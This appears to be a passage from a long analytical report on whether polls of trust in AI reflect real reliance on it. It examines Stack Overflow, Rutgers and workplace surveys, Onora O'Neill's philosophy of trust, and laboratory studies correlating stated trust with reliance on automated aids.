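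The employees who distrust AI may also be mostly different people from those who use it carelessly. Among all employees, 53% were willing to trust AI at work and 73% used it at least a few times a year. If everyone who trusted AI also used it, trusting employees would make up 73% of users (53/73), more than enough to account for the 66% who had skipped an evaluation. The headline figures alone therefore don't prove that anyone both distrusts AI and relies on it carelessly.

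The analysis of individual employees is more informative. Employees who trusted AI more used it more often, but the link almost disappeared (a coefficient of 0.05) once the model included their knowledge of AI, their employer's support and other factors. Employees with higher trust also examined AI output less critically (−0.24). These associations don't establish cause, but they suggest that a campaign to raise trust could increase use only slightly and reduce checking.

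Distrust was also a rare reason for avoiding AI. Of the 27% of employees who never used it at work, 58% said it wasn't helpful or needed for their job, and 12%, or about 3% of all employees, said they didn't trust it. The true share could be higher, because some of those who called AI unhelpful may have meant that they couldn't rely on it. The Tony Blair Institute's 38% comes from a broader question, since people who use AI can also name distrust as a barrier to using it more.

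Gillespie and colleagues warn against calling low trust in advanced economies a deficit, and suggest that it may be "appropriate rational caution". The Tony Blair Institute likewise calls for "justified trust", which it says marketing alone can't build. Both want AI systems and the rules around them to improve first, so that trust is warranted.

### Where distrust may still limit use

Defenders of the argument can accept all this but reply that it concerns the wrong kind of use. People may ask a chatbot to draft emails without trusting it, because a bad email does little harm and is easy to fix. The same people may refuse to let AI influence a diagnosis or a benefit claim, where errors do more harm and are harder to spot. A survey that counts how many people use AI would not show this refusal, because someone who uses it only for emails still counts as a user.

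The Tony Blair Institute draws a related distinction between AI that people choose to use and AI that organisations use on them. Patients, for example, don't decide whether a hospital buys a diagnostic system. If they distrust it, they may withhold their data or support politicians who would ban it. The system would then never be used, and no survey of users could detect this.

Some of the Melbourne figures fit this reply. Between 43% and 47% of employees in government, health care and transport regularly used AI at work, compared with 72% to 85% in information technology, media and finance. But jobs in the first group involve more physical work and often stricter rules, so distrust may not be the reason. Health care was also the most trusted use of AI in 42 of the 47 countries, despite its high stakes, perhaps because the survey said that doctors would use the AI to inform their own decisions.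 Better evidence of under-use would be people rejecting correct AI advice, as clinicians have done in some experiments.

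## The view that falling trust shows people are learning

Gillespie and colleagues found that people in 17 countries became less willing to rely on AI between 2022 and 2024, even as more employees used it at work. Some observers see such a fall as a sign that people are learning. They think people expected too much of AI at first, found its mistakes by using it, and now have a more accurate idea of what it can do.

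### Why a sensible user might come to trust AI less

New users have little to judge AI by except advertising, news stories and a few impressive answers. LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) quotes Andrey Korchak, a longtime chief technology officer, who often hears of people trying an AI coding agent (a program that carries out many steps by itself) "expecting magic". The agent then writes bad code or changes something it shouldn't.

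Many AI mistakes are also hard to spot at first. *What the AI trust gap means for enterprise SaaS* (2026), published by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, argues that developers have now used AI long enough to recognise answers that sound plausible but are wrong. A broken program often stops with an error message, but catching a plausible wrong answer requires knowledge of the subject.

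Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time, making 30 errors in every 100 answers. A new user who notices only 10 of those errors will think the tool is 90% accurate. With practice she notices 25, and her estimate falls to 75%. She has become a better judge of the same tool, since her estimate is now 5 points too high instead of 20.

She may still have good reason to use the tool, because drafts that are right three times in four can save time if she checks them. Falling trust and rising use can therefore come from the same experience. This is an advantage over the view that low trust holds back use, which has trouble explaining why trust and use so often move in opposite directions.

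Several people in the software industry think falling trust shows that developers are learning. Erin Yepis, a senior analyst at Stack Overflow, told LeadDev that developers are finding out where AI fits into their work, as "initial enthusiasm gives way to realism". Raj Kesarapalli, a director at the security company Black Duck, also told LeadDev that developers' trust is becoming more realistic as they gain experience. Ryan Donovan of Stack Overflow thinks developers' mistrust of AI can be good.

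Steve Fenton, who works at the software company Octopus Deploy, goes further in The New Stack's *We Don't Trust AI (and That's a Good Thing)*. He writes that higher trust is "not an outcome we should strive for", because it could make developers less vigilant. He once worked on a system that handled 4 million requests every five minutes, where a one-in-a-million fault would occur 1,152 times a day. But this example supports careful checking more than low trust. A developer could believe that AI code is almost always right and still check it because the system runs it so often.

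### The Stack Overflow survey

The best-known evidence for the learning view is Stack Overflow's annual survey of software developers. Since 2023, Stack Overflow has asked them how much they trust the accuracy of AI tools' output. That year, 3% trusted it highly and 39% somewhat, according to Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023). Wright (2023), in *Developers*, adds that 27% distrusted it and 31% were neutral. The 2024 and 2025 results come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and Stack Overflow (2025).

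| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Neutral | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | About 22% | 46% |

Trust did not fall in the first year; the whole fall came between 2024 and 2025. Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey Shows the Gap Between AI Use and Trust* (2024) reported a widening gap, but the gap widened because use rose.

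Trust in AI output in 2025 is reported as either 33% or 29%. The 33% combines the 3.1% who highly trusted it with the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%, which matches the "somewhat trust" answers alone (40.3% and 29.6%). The fall is 10 or 11 points on either count. Comparing the 43% for 2024 with the 29% for 2025 would mix the two measures and wrongly give a fall of 14 points.

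In 2025, 66% of developers asked about their frustrations with AI had met solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. A new user would miss errors of this kind, so the complaint fits the view that people are learning. But the question about frustrations was new that year, so we can't tell whether more developers were noticing such errors than before. The percentages also don't measure how often these problems came up, because developers ticked every problem they had met, however rarely.

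More experienced developers trusted AI output slightly less. Of those with at least ten years' experience, 31% trusted it and 47% distrusted it, compared with 34% and 43% of those in their first five years of work. Experienced developers are probably better at spotting errors. But they also use AI less (47% use it daily, compared with 56% of early-career developers), so their lower trust is unlikely to come from more experience with AI.

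### How much of the fall is real

Much of the fall in trust in 2025 seems to come from a change in who answered. Stack Overflow appears to have asked only AI users about trust in 2024 and everyone in 2025. In 2024, 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the number who said they currently used AI tools. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, almost as many as answered the question on AI use, where 21.5% said they did not use AI.

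The change in trust among users alone can be estimated. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that in 2025, 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI. Daily users were 47.1% of the sample and weekly users 17.7%, so daily and weekly users who trusted AI made up about 28.4% of the sample. Overall, 32.7% of the sample trusted AI, so the remaining 4.3% were occasional users or non-users. If they were all non-users, trust among users was 36%, and if they were all occasional users, it was 42%. Trust among users therefore fell by between 1 and 7 points, rather than 10.

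Distrust among users probably rose. If three-quarters of non-users distrusted AI in 2025, about 38% of users did too, up from 30% the year before. Even if every non-user distrusted it, about 31% of users would have as well.

The same change affects the drop in favourable views of AI tools from 72% to 60%, which is often cited alongside the fall in trust. Judging by the number of answers, Stack Overflow put this question in 2024 only to developers who used AI or planned to. In 2025 it also included the 16% who did neither. If none of that 16% had a favourable view, 71% of the others did, almost the same share as in 2024.

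Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) mentions a different problem, a neutral answer option that it says was new in 2025. But the 2024 results already include one, so adding that option can't explain the fall in trust.

The sample may also have become less representative. Responses fell from about 65,000 in 2024 to 49,000 in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own channels, so its most engaged users are more likely to take part (Waters, 2026). Developers who now ask a chatbot their questions have less reason to visit the site and see the survey. If they also trust AI more, the survey overstates distrust among developers as a whole.

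Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in how people read its results. In *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, responds to the rise in distrust by calling for AI that draws on curated human knowledge, which Stack Overflow sells.

A survey by DORA, a Google research programme that studies how organisations build software, suggests instead that trust is rising. According to TechTarget (2025), the share of respondents with little or no trust in AI fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while use rose from 76% to 90%. TechTarget also reports that the share with at least "somewhat" trust fell from 87.9% to 70%, but those figures can't be comparable. If 39.2% had little or no trust in 2024, at most 60.8% could have had more, so trust by this measure rose by about 9 points. Trust was still modest. Google's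 *How are developers using AI?* (2025) found that only 24% had "a lot" or "a great deal" of trust.

### The new question in 2026

The latest Stack Overflow survey, published in October 2026, can't settle whether falling trust shows that people are learning, because the answer options changed. Developers could now say under what conditions they trust output from AI tools or agents, and 14,304 people answered (Stack Overflow, 2026).

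| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust in AI and reports an increase from 31% in 2025 to more than 87% in 2026. The 31% matches neither of the figures Stack Overflow gave for 2025, and the comparison would be unsound even with the right figure because the answer options changed. A developer who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose "low-risk work tasks only" in 2026 without changing her mind, and Stack Overflow would now count her as trusting AI.

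The most popular answer may not describe trust, since people hardly need to trust output they can easily check. Still, the new answers reveal more about warranted reliance than the old ones did, because they mention the stakes and the ease of checking. Nearly half of developers say their trust depends on verification, which supports the learning view better than the fall in trust in 2025 does. However, there is no earlier figure to show that they learned to do this.

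Comparisons of use also need care. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool at work, up from 79% who used AI tools in 2025. But Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that the 2026 question asked people to tick the kinds of tool they used, whereas earlier editions asked whether they used AI in their "development process".

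### When falling trust makes people more accurate

Even a genuine fall in trust would not be evidence of better calibration without data on how accurate the tools were. The user who lowered her estimate from 90% to 75% came closer to the truth because the tool's accuracy stayed at 70%. If it had risen to 95%, she would have gone from overestimating it by 20 points to underestimating it by 20.

| Believed accuracy | True accuracy | Error at first | Error later |
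|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 90% to 75% | Stays at 70% | 20 points too high | 5 points too high |
| Falls from 90% to 75% | Rises from 70% to 95% | 20 points too high | 20 points too low |
| Stays at 75% | Rises from 75% to 95% | None | 20 points too low |
| Rises from 60% to 75% | Rises from 70% to 95% | 10 points too low | 20 points too low |

In the last row, people trust the tool more each year, but their calibration gets worse because the tool improves faster than their opinion of it. A rise or fall in trust therefore doesn't show by itself whether calibration is getting better or worse.

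A fall in trust can save or waste money, depending on the tool's actual accuracy. Suppose an error costs $100 and a check that catches every error costs $15, so checking saves money when accuracy is below 85%. A user whose estimate of the tool's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% will start checking its answers. If the tool is actually 70% accurate, checking cuts her average cost per answer from $30 to $15. If it is 95% accurate, checking raises her average cost from $5 to $15.

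A single figure for trust also hides differences between tasks. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time when it writes a short function and 55% when it redesigns a whole program, and developers believe it is right 75% of the time on both. If they do equal amounts of each, their average estimate is correct, but they can't tell which task the tool does well. They will check both, at $15 an answer. If experience moves their estimates to 90% and 60%, they can stop checking the short functions, and the average cost falls to $10. Their average estimate is still 75%, so a trust poll would not show what they had learned.

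Learning can even raise trust. A developer who splits her work evenly between these two tasks sees the tool succeed 75% of the time. If she learns to give it short functions four times out of five, that rises to 87%. This may partly explain why daily users trust AI more than weekly users, which would otherwise count against the view that use reveals errors and so lowers trust. Another possible reason is that people who find AI accurate are more likely to use it every day. But if learning can raise trust as well as lower it, a fall in trust is weaker evidence that people are learning.

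Trust can fall even as a tool improves if people start giving it harder work. Suppose a tool's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% on easy tasks and from 30% to 60% on hard ones. A developer who used to give it only easy tasks now gives it equal numbers of both. She sees its success rate fall from 80% to 77.5%, even though it has improved on both kinds of task. Her lower trust would accurately reflect her own results but would be a poor guide to whether the tool had improved.

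### A moving standard

AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. Dubach, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*, cites tests by the research organisation METR that estimate how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. The figure was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. METR warns that progress may be slower on messier real work, and these figures don't show how accurate either model is on everyday tasks. But a developer who still judges AI by its abilities in 2023 is judging systems that few people now use.

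Outdated doubts may also last longer than outdated confidence. People who overestimate a tool keep using it and run into its errors, while those who underestimate it may stop using it and so not notice when it improves. Korchak says that many people give up after a bad first attempt, without finding out that better prompts or more reasonable expectations would have helped.

Better systems don't warrant more trust in every use, however. The share of developers using agents rose from 31% in the 2025 survey to 59% in a smaller Stack Overflow survey in April 2026. An agent that changes files by itself can do more damage than a chatbot that suggests a few lines of code. If an agent's error costs $1,000 and a check still costs $15, checking saves money until accuracy reaches 98.5%. If a chatbot's error costs only $100, a developer could therefore be right to check the work of an agent that is 98%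 accurate but use suggestions from a chatbot that is 90% accurate without checking them.

Developers seem to distinguish between tasks. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI use it to generate code in areas they know, and only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Ardan Labs adds that about 75% of respondents rate AI as useful for writing code, where they can test the result, and 35% for communication. These answers fit the view that developers are learning, but company rules or the harm a failure could cause might also keep AI away from live systems, whatever developers believe about its accuracy. To find out whether those beliefs have become more accurate, a researcher would need to compare developers' estimates of the tools' accuracy on particular tasks each year with the tools' actual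 accuracy on the same tasks.

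## The view that polls measure something other than reliance

The third view holds that stated trust is a poor guide to reliance. The first two treat it as a rough guide and differ over whether a low or falling figure is bad news. A person deciding whether to paste a chatbot's summary into a report is judging one output for one task. If a pollster asks her whether she trusts AI, she may think of technology companies, the president, her children's job prospects or the end of the world. Even a sincere answer can therefore be almost useless for predicting what she will do with the summary.

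People's feelings about AI also differ greatly by subject. In two surveys in 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans what impact they expected AI to have on 13 areas of life. For medical research, 57% expected a positive impact, but for privacy and data security only 6% did. Many people also worry about what others might do with AI. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found Americans much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. But fear of AI-written scams is not a reason to refuse AI's help with a spreadsheet.

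### O'Neill on well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, argued against trust polls at a time of concern that Britons no longer trusted doctors, police and politicians. She says she might trust her doctor with a sore throat but not a heart attack, and her bank with a current account but not her life savings. To answer a pollster, people have to average such judgements into one reply. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she says the sensible response to "Do you trust elementary school teachers?" is "To do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

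O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, distinguishes attitudes from judgements. A judgement concerns a particular case and is poor if it ignores the evidence. An attitude towards a whole class, such as journalists, need not depend on evidence, so it may persist whatever individual journalists do. She therefore argues that nobody can work out who is trustworthy from polls about who is trusted. Many savers wrongly trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, and many parents wrongly mistrusted the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella.

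More trust is therefore not an aim in itself. O'Neill wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. Suppose half the AI tools on sale are good and half are bad. People in one town trust only the good half, and people in another trust only the bad half. A poll could easily find the same level of trust in both towns.

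O'Neill also compares what people say with what they do. Britons who expressed distrust still drank tap water, took medicines and called the police. One objection is that they had no choice. She replies that people who really mistrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. She accepts that when people cannot opt out, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. That leaves only what they say, which she also doubts because it proves unreliable when people do have a choice.

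This part of her argument fits AI less well. Someone who drinks tap water has relied on it, but someone who reads a chatbot's answer can still check it before acting, so using AI is weaker evidence of trust. The number of users is therefore not a good guide to warranted reliance, though polls may be a bad one too. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) likewise warns against inferring calibration from use alone.

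### Whether anyone can trust AI

Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for any attitude to a machine. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". On many accounts, this means expecting the other party to show goodwill or honour a commitment. A person relies on a chair to hold her up, but it doesn't betray her if it breaks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". She counted firms and government bodies as agents. On her account, people can trust or distrust the company that makes a chatbot, but they can trust the chatbot itself only if it is also an agent, which most of these philosophers deny.

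Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) reply in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* that even if AI can't take part in a genuine relationship of trust, people may treat it as though it could, and the evidence suggests that they do. In one study the paper cites, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

Everett and colleagues divide trust in AI into performance trust, which concerns whether a system works, and moral trust, which concerns whether it seems ethical and sincere. The balance between them varied across the 20 AI systems in one study, where performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps and morality was stronger for autonomous killer drones. They conclude that "Trust which AI to do what?" should replace the question "Do people trust AI?", which is close to O'Neill's response about teachers.

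Either view is a problem for anyone who treats trust polls as measures of reliance. If the philosophers are right, a respondent who says she doesn't trust AI may be denying only the extra factor that distinguishes trust from reliance, while relying on AI every day with good reason. If people do extend moral trust to AI, her answer mixes a judgement of how well it works with a judgement of whether it is good, and one question can't separate them. She might, for example, distrust a face recognition system because she thinks it is extremely accurate.

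### The Rutgers monitor

Evidence for this view comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University. They questioned 5,154 US adults for the latest survey, between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* compares the results with a survey of 4,767 people in late 2024. In both surveys, people were asked how confident they were that AI would act in the public interest.

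| Share of US adults | Late 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident that AI will act in the public interest | 46% | 46% |
| Democrats who are confident | 56% | 44% |
| Republicans who are confident | 45% | 56% |
| Have used at least one major AI tool | 50% | 72% |
| Employed adults who use AI for work | 32% | 44% |
| Say they understand the basics of how AI works | 50% | 59% |
| Angry about AI | 19% | 30% |

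Megan Schumann, who reported the first survey for Rutgers in February 2025, gave the overall figure as 47%, counting those with "a fair amount" or "a great deal" of confidence. The one-point difference hardly matters. The two parties had changed places, but anyone who saw only the overall figures would think opinion had stayed the same.

The share of people who had used AI rose by 22 percentage points, but confidence did not rise. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says that "using a tool and trusting it fully are two different things". Among employed adults, 44% use AI for work and 31% say their job requires it, so as many as seven in ten of those who use it at work may have no choice. By O'Neill's reasoning, required use is evidence of neither trust nor mistrust.

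PureSpectrum, a market research company, recruited the monitor's respondents online to fill quotas for age, gender, race, ethnicity and region rather than drawing them at random, so the survey may misstate how many Americans use AI. The changes within each party are harder to dismiss, because they are large and other pollsters have found Republicans becoming the more favourable party.

### Why accuracy is a poor explanation

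Democrats and Republicans can use the same AI systems, so confidence should have risen in both parties if people noticed the systems becoming more accurate, and fallen in both if people discovered more errors. Instead, confidence fell by 12 points among Democrats and rose by 11 among Republicans. The average of the two changes is (−12 + 11) / 2 = −0.5 points, and each party moved 11.5 points away from that average, in opposite directions. An improvement that everyone noticed would have raised the average, which stayed close to zero even though AI improved greatly over those two years.

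Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally often, which makes it less likely that different experiences of its accuracy explain the exchange. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, while 20% and 19% had not used it. They might use it for different tasks, or disagree about whether its answers on politics are right, but then they should also differ in how far they trust what it tells them. The Quinnipiac University Poll found almost no difference in March, when 29% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats said they could trust AI information "hardly ever".

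People might also have changed party without changing their minds about AI. The Rutgers figures can't rule this out, but an implausibly large number of people would have had to switch. For departures alone to lower the share of Democrats confident in AI from 56% to 44%, more than a fifth of the party's supporters would have had to leave, all of them confident in AI.

The change of government is a more likely cause. Democrats and Republicans had similar views of AI companies in 2024 and sharply different ones by 2026, according to the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of companies' reputations (Washington Times, 2026). In between, a new administration took office that promotes AI and has reversed some federal oversight of it. Trust in information from government agencies also shifted along party lines over the same period, falling particularly sharply among Democrats (AP-NORC, 2026). AI may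 have become one more issue on which people judge the president. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that a majority disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans as a whole.

Such a shift in trust can be rational, because whether AI acts in the public interest depends partly on who controls it and what they use it for. A Democrat who expects the administration to use AI badly, or to let companies do so, has a reason to lose confidence even if every chatbot has become more accurate. That is a reason to vote or campaign differently, but it has no bearing on whether to check a chatbot's arithmetic.

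If this explanation is right, party should matter more when the question is more general. Two polls from early 2026 fit that pattern. In February, YouGov (2026) asked how much people trust AI, without naming a task, and Republicans were more trusting than Democrats. A month later, Quinnipiac asked about information from AI and found no real gap. The two pollsters use different methods, so the comparison is only suggestive. The parties also differed widely on AI's dangers, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

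### Claimed and tested knowledge

The Rutgers researchers also compared people's claimed knowledge of AI with their actual knowledge. Respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and scored 48% on average. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. Since daily users make up 27% of adults, about half of other adults must have claimed the same understanding, and their average score must have been just under 48%. Daily users were therefore about 30 percentage points more likely to claim understanding but scored only about one point higher.

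Ognyanova concludes that use seems to raise confidence much faster than it raises knowledge. Alternatively, people who already felt confident may have been more willing to use AI every day. Guessing would get half of the statements right if people had to choose between "accurate" and "inaccurate", but the 2024 test also offered "not sure", so even a low score of 48% can be better than guessing.

These results weaken the view that people learn about AI by using it, but do not refute it. The test covered facts about AI, and a lawyer who knows none of them may still have learned that chatbots invent court cases. The results cast more doubt on self-reports. If people's claims to understand AI are a weak guide to their knowledge of it, their claims to trust it may be an equally weak guide to how well they use it.

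### Where general attitudes still matter

Defenders of trust polls can grant most of this and reply that reliance isn't the only thing worth measuring. Governments regulate AI as a whole, or at least in broad categories, and voters' general attitudes affect what governments do. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted as little as possible. But confidence in AI only loosely predicts whether people want strict regulation. Republicans are now the more confident party, yet 57% of them favour it, compared with 62% of Democrats.

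General attitudes also matter for consent. Fewer than one in ten of the Rutgers respondents would let AI decide by itself who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% would keep AI out entirely. A job applicant can't choose whether an employer's software screens her, so her behaviour doesn't show whether she accepts it. O'Neill's doubts about mere words have less force here, because someone who says she doesn't want a machine to judge her has withheld her consent, whatever she would do with a chatbot's advice. Irlenbusch adds that people may resist AI on principle, out of concern for dignity or human agency. A more accurate system would not meet that objection.

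First adoption is a harder case, because people who have never used AI have little but a general impression to go on. Ognyanova said in Schumann's article that AI adoption was "still premised on public trust". In the Annenberg survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. That 25-point gap is much wider than the 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on the same question, so general attitudes aren't only a matter of party. Bad impressions may keep people away from AI, or using it may improve their impressions. But the Rutgers figures show that many people can try AI for the first time without the public's overall confidence rising.

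The objection is weakest against questions about the accuracy of what AI produces. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%, and the share of workers concerned that it might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Trust in information from AI hardly changed. If people had answered the trust question based on their general mood about AI, trust should have fallen too. Along with the lack of a party gap, this suggests that respondents judge accuracy separately. But "information generated by AI" covers everything from recipes to drug doses, so the question is ambiguous even to a respondent thinking only of accuracy.

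## Whether people who report more trust rely on AI more

If low trust keeps people from using AI, people who report more trust should rely on it more. If falling trust shows that people are learning, each person's reliance should change along with their trust. If polls measure something other than reliance, people's answers should reveal little about what they do. Polls can't test these predictions because they record only what people say. In laboratory studies, researchers can ask participants how much they trust an automated aid and then count how often they follow it.

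### The average across studies

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Patton's doctoral thesis, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), includes an earlier version of the review with detailed figures. Patton searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the field's main conference for papers on trust together with dependence, compliance or reliance. Patton included only studies with both a trust questionnaire and a record of behaviour, such as how often people switched the automation on or agreed with it. Studies that reported only how accurate people's decisions were didn't qualify, because accuracy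 alone doesn't show whether people followed the aid.

The average correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A correlation of 0.15 means that differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in reliance (0.15² = 0.0225). If trust and reliance both follow bell curves, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also have above-average reliance. That figure would be 50% with no relationship and 67% with a correlation of 0.5.

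The evidence behind this average is uneven. Patton lists 25 correlations from ten studies published between 1992 and 2022, so they concern older automation rather than chatbots. They range from −0.23 to 0.71. Their average, weighted by sample size, is 0.16, but half of the weight comes from one study by Chien and colleagues, and without it the average falls to 0.10. The highest correlation comes from only six people, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.24 to 0.97. Patton also notes that one study gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a non-significant one. Such omissions tend to make the average too high.

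Trust may predict how closely people watch a system better than it predicts how often they follow it. In the studies that tracked eye movements, people with more trust looked at the automation less, with an average correlation of −0.31. Gillespie and colleagues similarly found that employees with higher trust examined AI output less critically. But the eye-tracking average comes from only three correlations, none with more than 35 people. Patton left out a fourth study, in which people could click to see more information before accepting the automation's advice, because clicking takes more effort than glancing. In that study, people with more trust checked more (a correlation of 0.35). Clicking for more information is closer to how someone would check a chatbot's answer, so the evidence on checking is mixed.

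Patton and Wickens also looked separately at experiments in which researchers varied the automation's accuracy. Greater accuracy increased both trust and reliance, but it increased trust about twice as much. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, explain that this compares effect sizes, which express a change relative to how much people differ. For example, if a more accurate aid raises trust by 1 point on a scale where people typically differ by 1.25 points, the effect size is 0.8. If it raises reliance by 8 percentage points where people typically differ by 20, the effect size is 0.4, half as large. The experiments show that trust and reliance can rise together when a system improves, even if the people who trust it most aren't the ones who rely on it most. They don't show that trust rose too much or that reliance rose too little.

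### What else affects reliance

The link is weak partly because people also consider how well they could do without help. In an experiment reported in Patton's thesis, participants managing a simulated warehouse used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. Someone who rates a tool at 5 out of 10 and himself at 3 has more reason to use it than someone who rates the tool at 8 and herself at 9, even though he trusts it less. Trust polls don't usually include a question about how well people would do without AI.

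Workload and the type of task matter too. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a US Army study of 17 active-duty aviators. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators handled four simulated tasks at once: monitoring systems, answering communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70% accurate in half the trials and 90% accurate in the others. They completed a questionnaire on their general trust in automation before the trials and one on their trust in this system after each trial.

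Aviators with higher general trust also reported more trust in this system. But neither kind of trust predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they turned it on unprompted, or whether they accepted the system's prompts to use it. Unprompted use varied widely by task. Aviators turned the automation on unprompted in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. They were more likely to accept a prompt when they reported a heavier workload.

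Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, but 17 people are too few to show that trust has no effect. In a sample that size, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.3, a study of 17 people would detect it only about one time in five. Detecting a correlation of 0.15 four times out of five would take about 350 people, and only one of the studies Patton lists, by Chien and colleagues, had that many. The task effects are more convincing because they were large enough to detect even in a small sample.

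Social pressure can also lead people to rely on sources they trust less. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about getting help with their studies. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them questions for fear of looking incompetent. They often used AI, even though they doubted its accuracy, because it was private and always available. One student called AI "terrible at math" but added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

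Pal and colleagues interviewed only eight volunteers, so they can't show how common this is, and they relied on the students' own accounts of what they did. The students may also have checked AI's answers before using them. Still, the interviews show how someone could answer a trust poll honestly but give a misleading impression of how she uses AI.

### Studies that find a stronger link

Some experiments have found a closer relationship between trust and reliance. Pharmer and colleagues had students steer a simulated ship away from collisions with the help of a decision aid. Each student faced 40 scenarios, 32 of which required a turn. The aid gave the right advice on 28 of those 32 in the first experiment (72 students) and on 24 in the second (56 students). The correlation between trust and following the aid was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 among students who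 saw how confident the aid was in its advice and 0.67 among those who did not.

Pharmer and colleagues call these correlations relatively low, because even a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in reliance unexplained. But the correlations are three to four times Patton's average. At 0.67, about 73% of people with above-average trust would also have above-average reliance.

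The wording and timing of the trust question may explain much of the difference. The students had all just used the same aid when they were asked whether they trusted it to give accurate advice, and the next question was whether they had followed that advice. Some may have remembered usually following it and inferred that they must have trusted the aid. A poll about AI in general doesn't refer to a recent experience that all the respondents share.

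The kind of trust also matters. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. Participants then talked to an AI assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided again. The assistant didn't tell them what to decide, but the researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following its advice. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% switched, depending on the version of the assistant.

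Participants who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to reject the budget after the conversation, with a standardised coefficient of 0.21. Emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel about relying on something, had no detectable effect on the decision. Yazan and colleagues also measured how much the conversation reduced people's confidence in the experts. On this measure, the coefficient was 0.20 for trust in competence and −0.20 for emotional trust. If a pollster combined the two kinds of trust into one score, these effects would cancel out, and trust would seem unrelated to persuasion.

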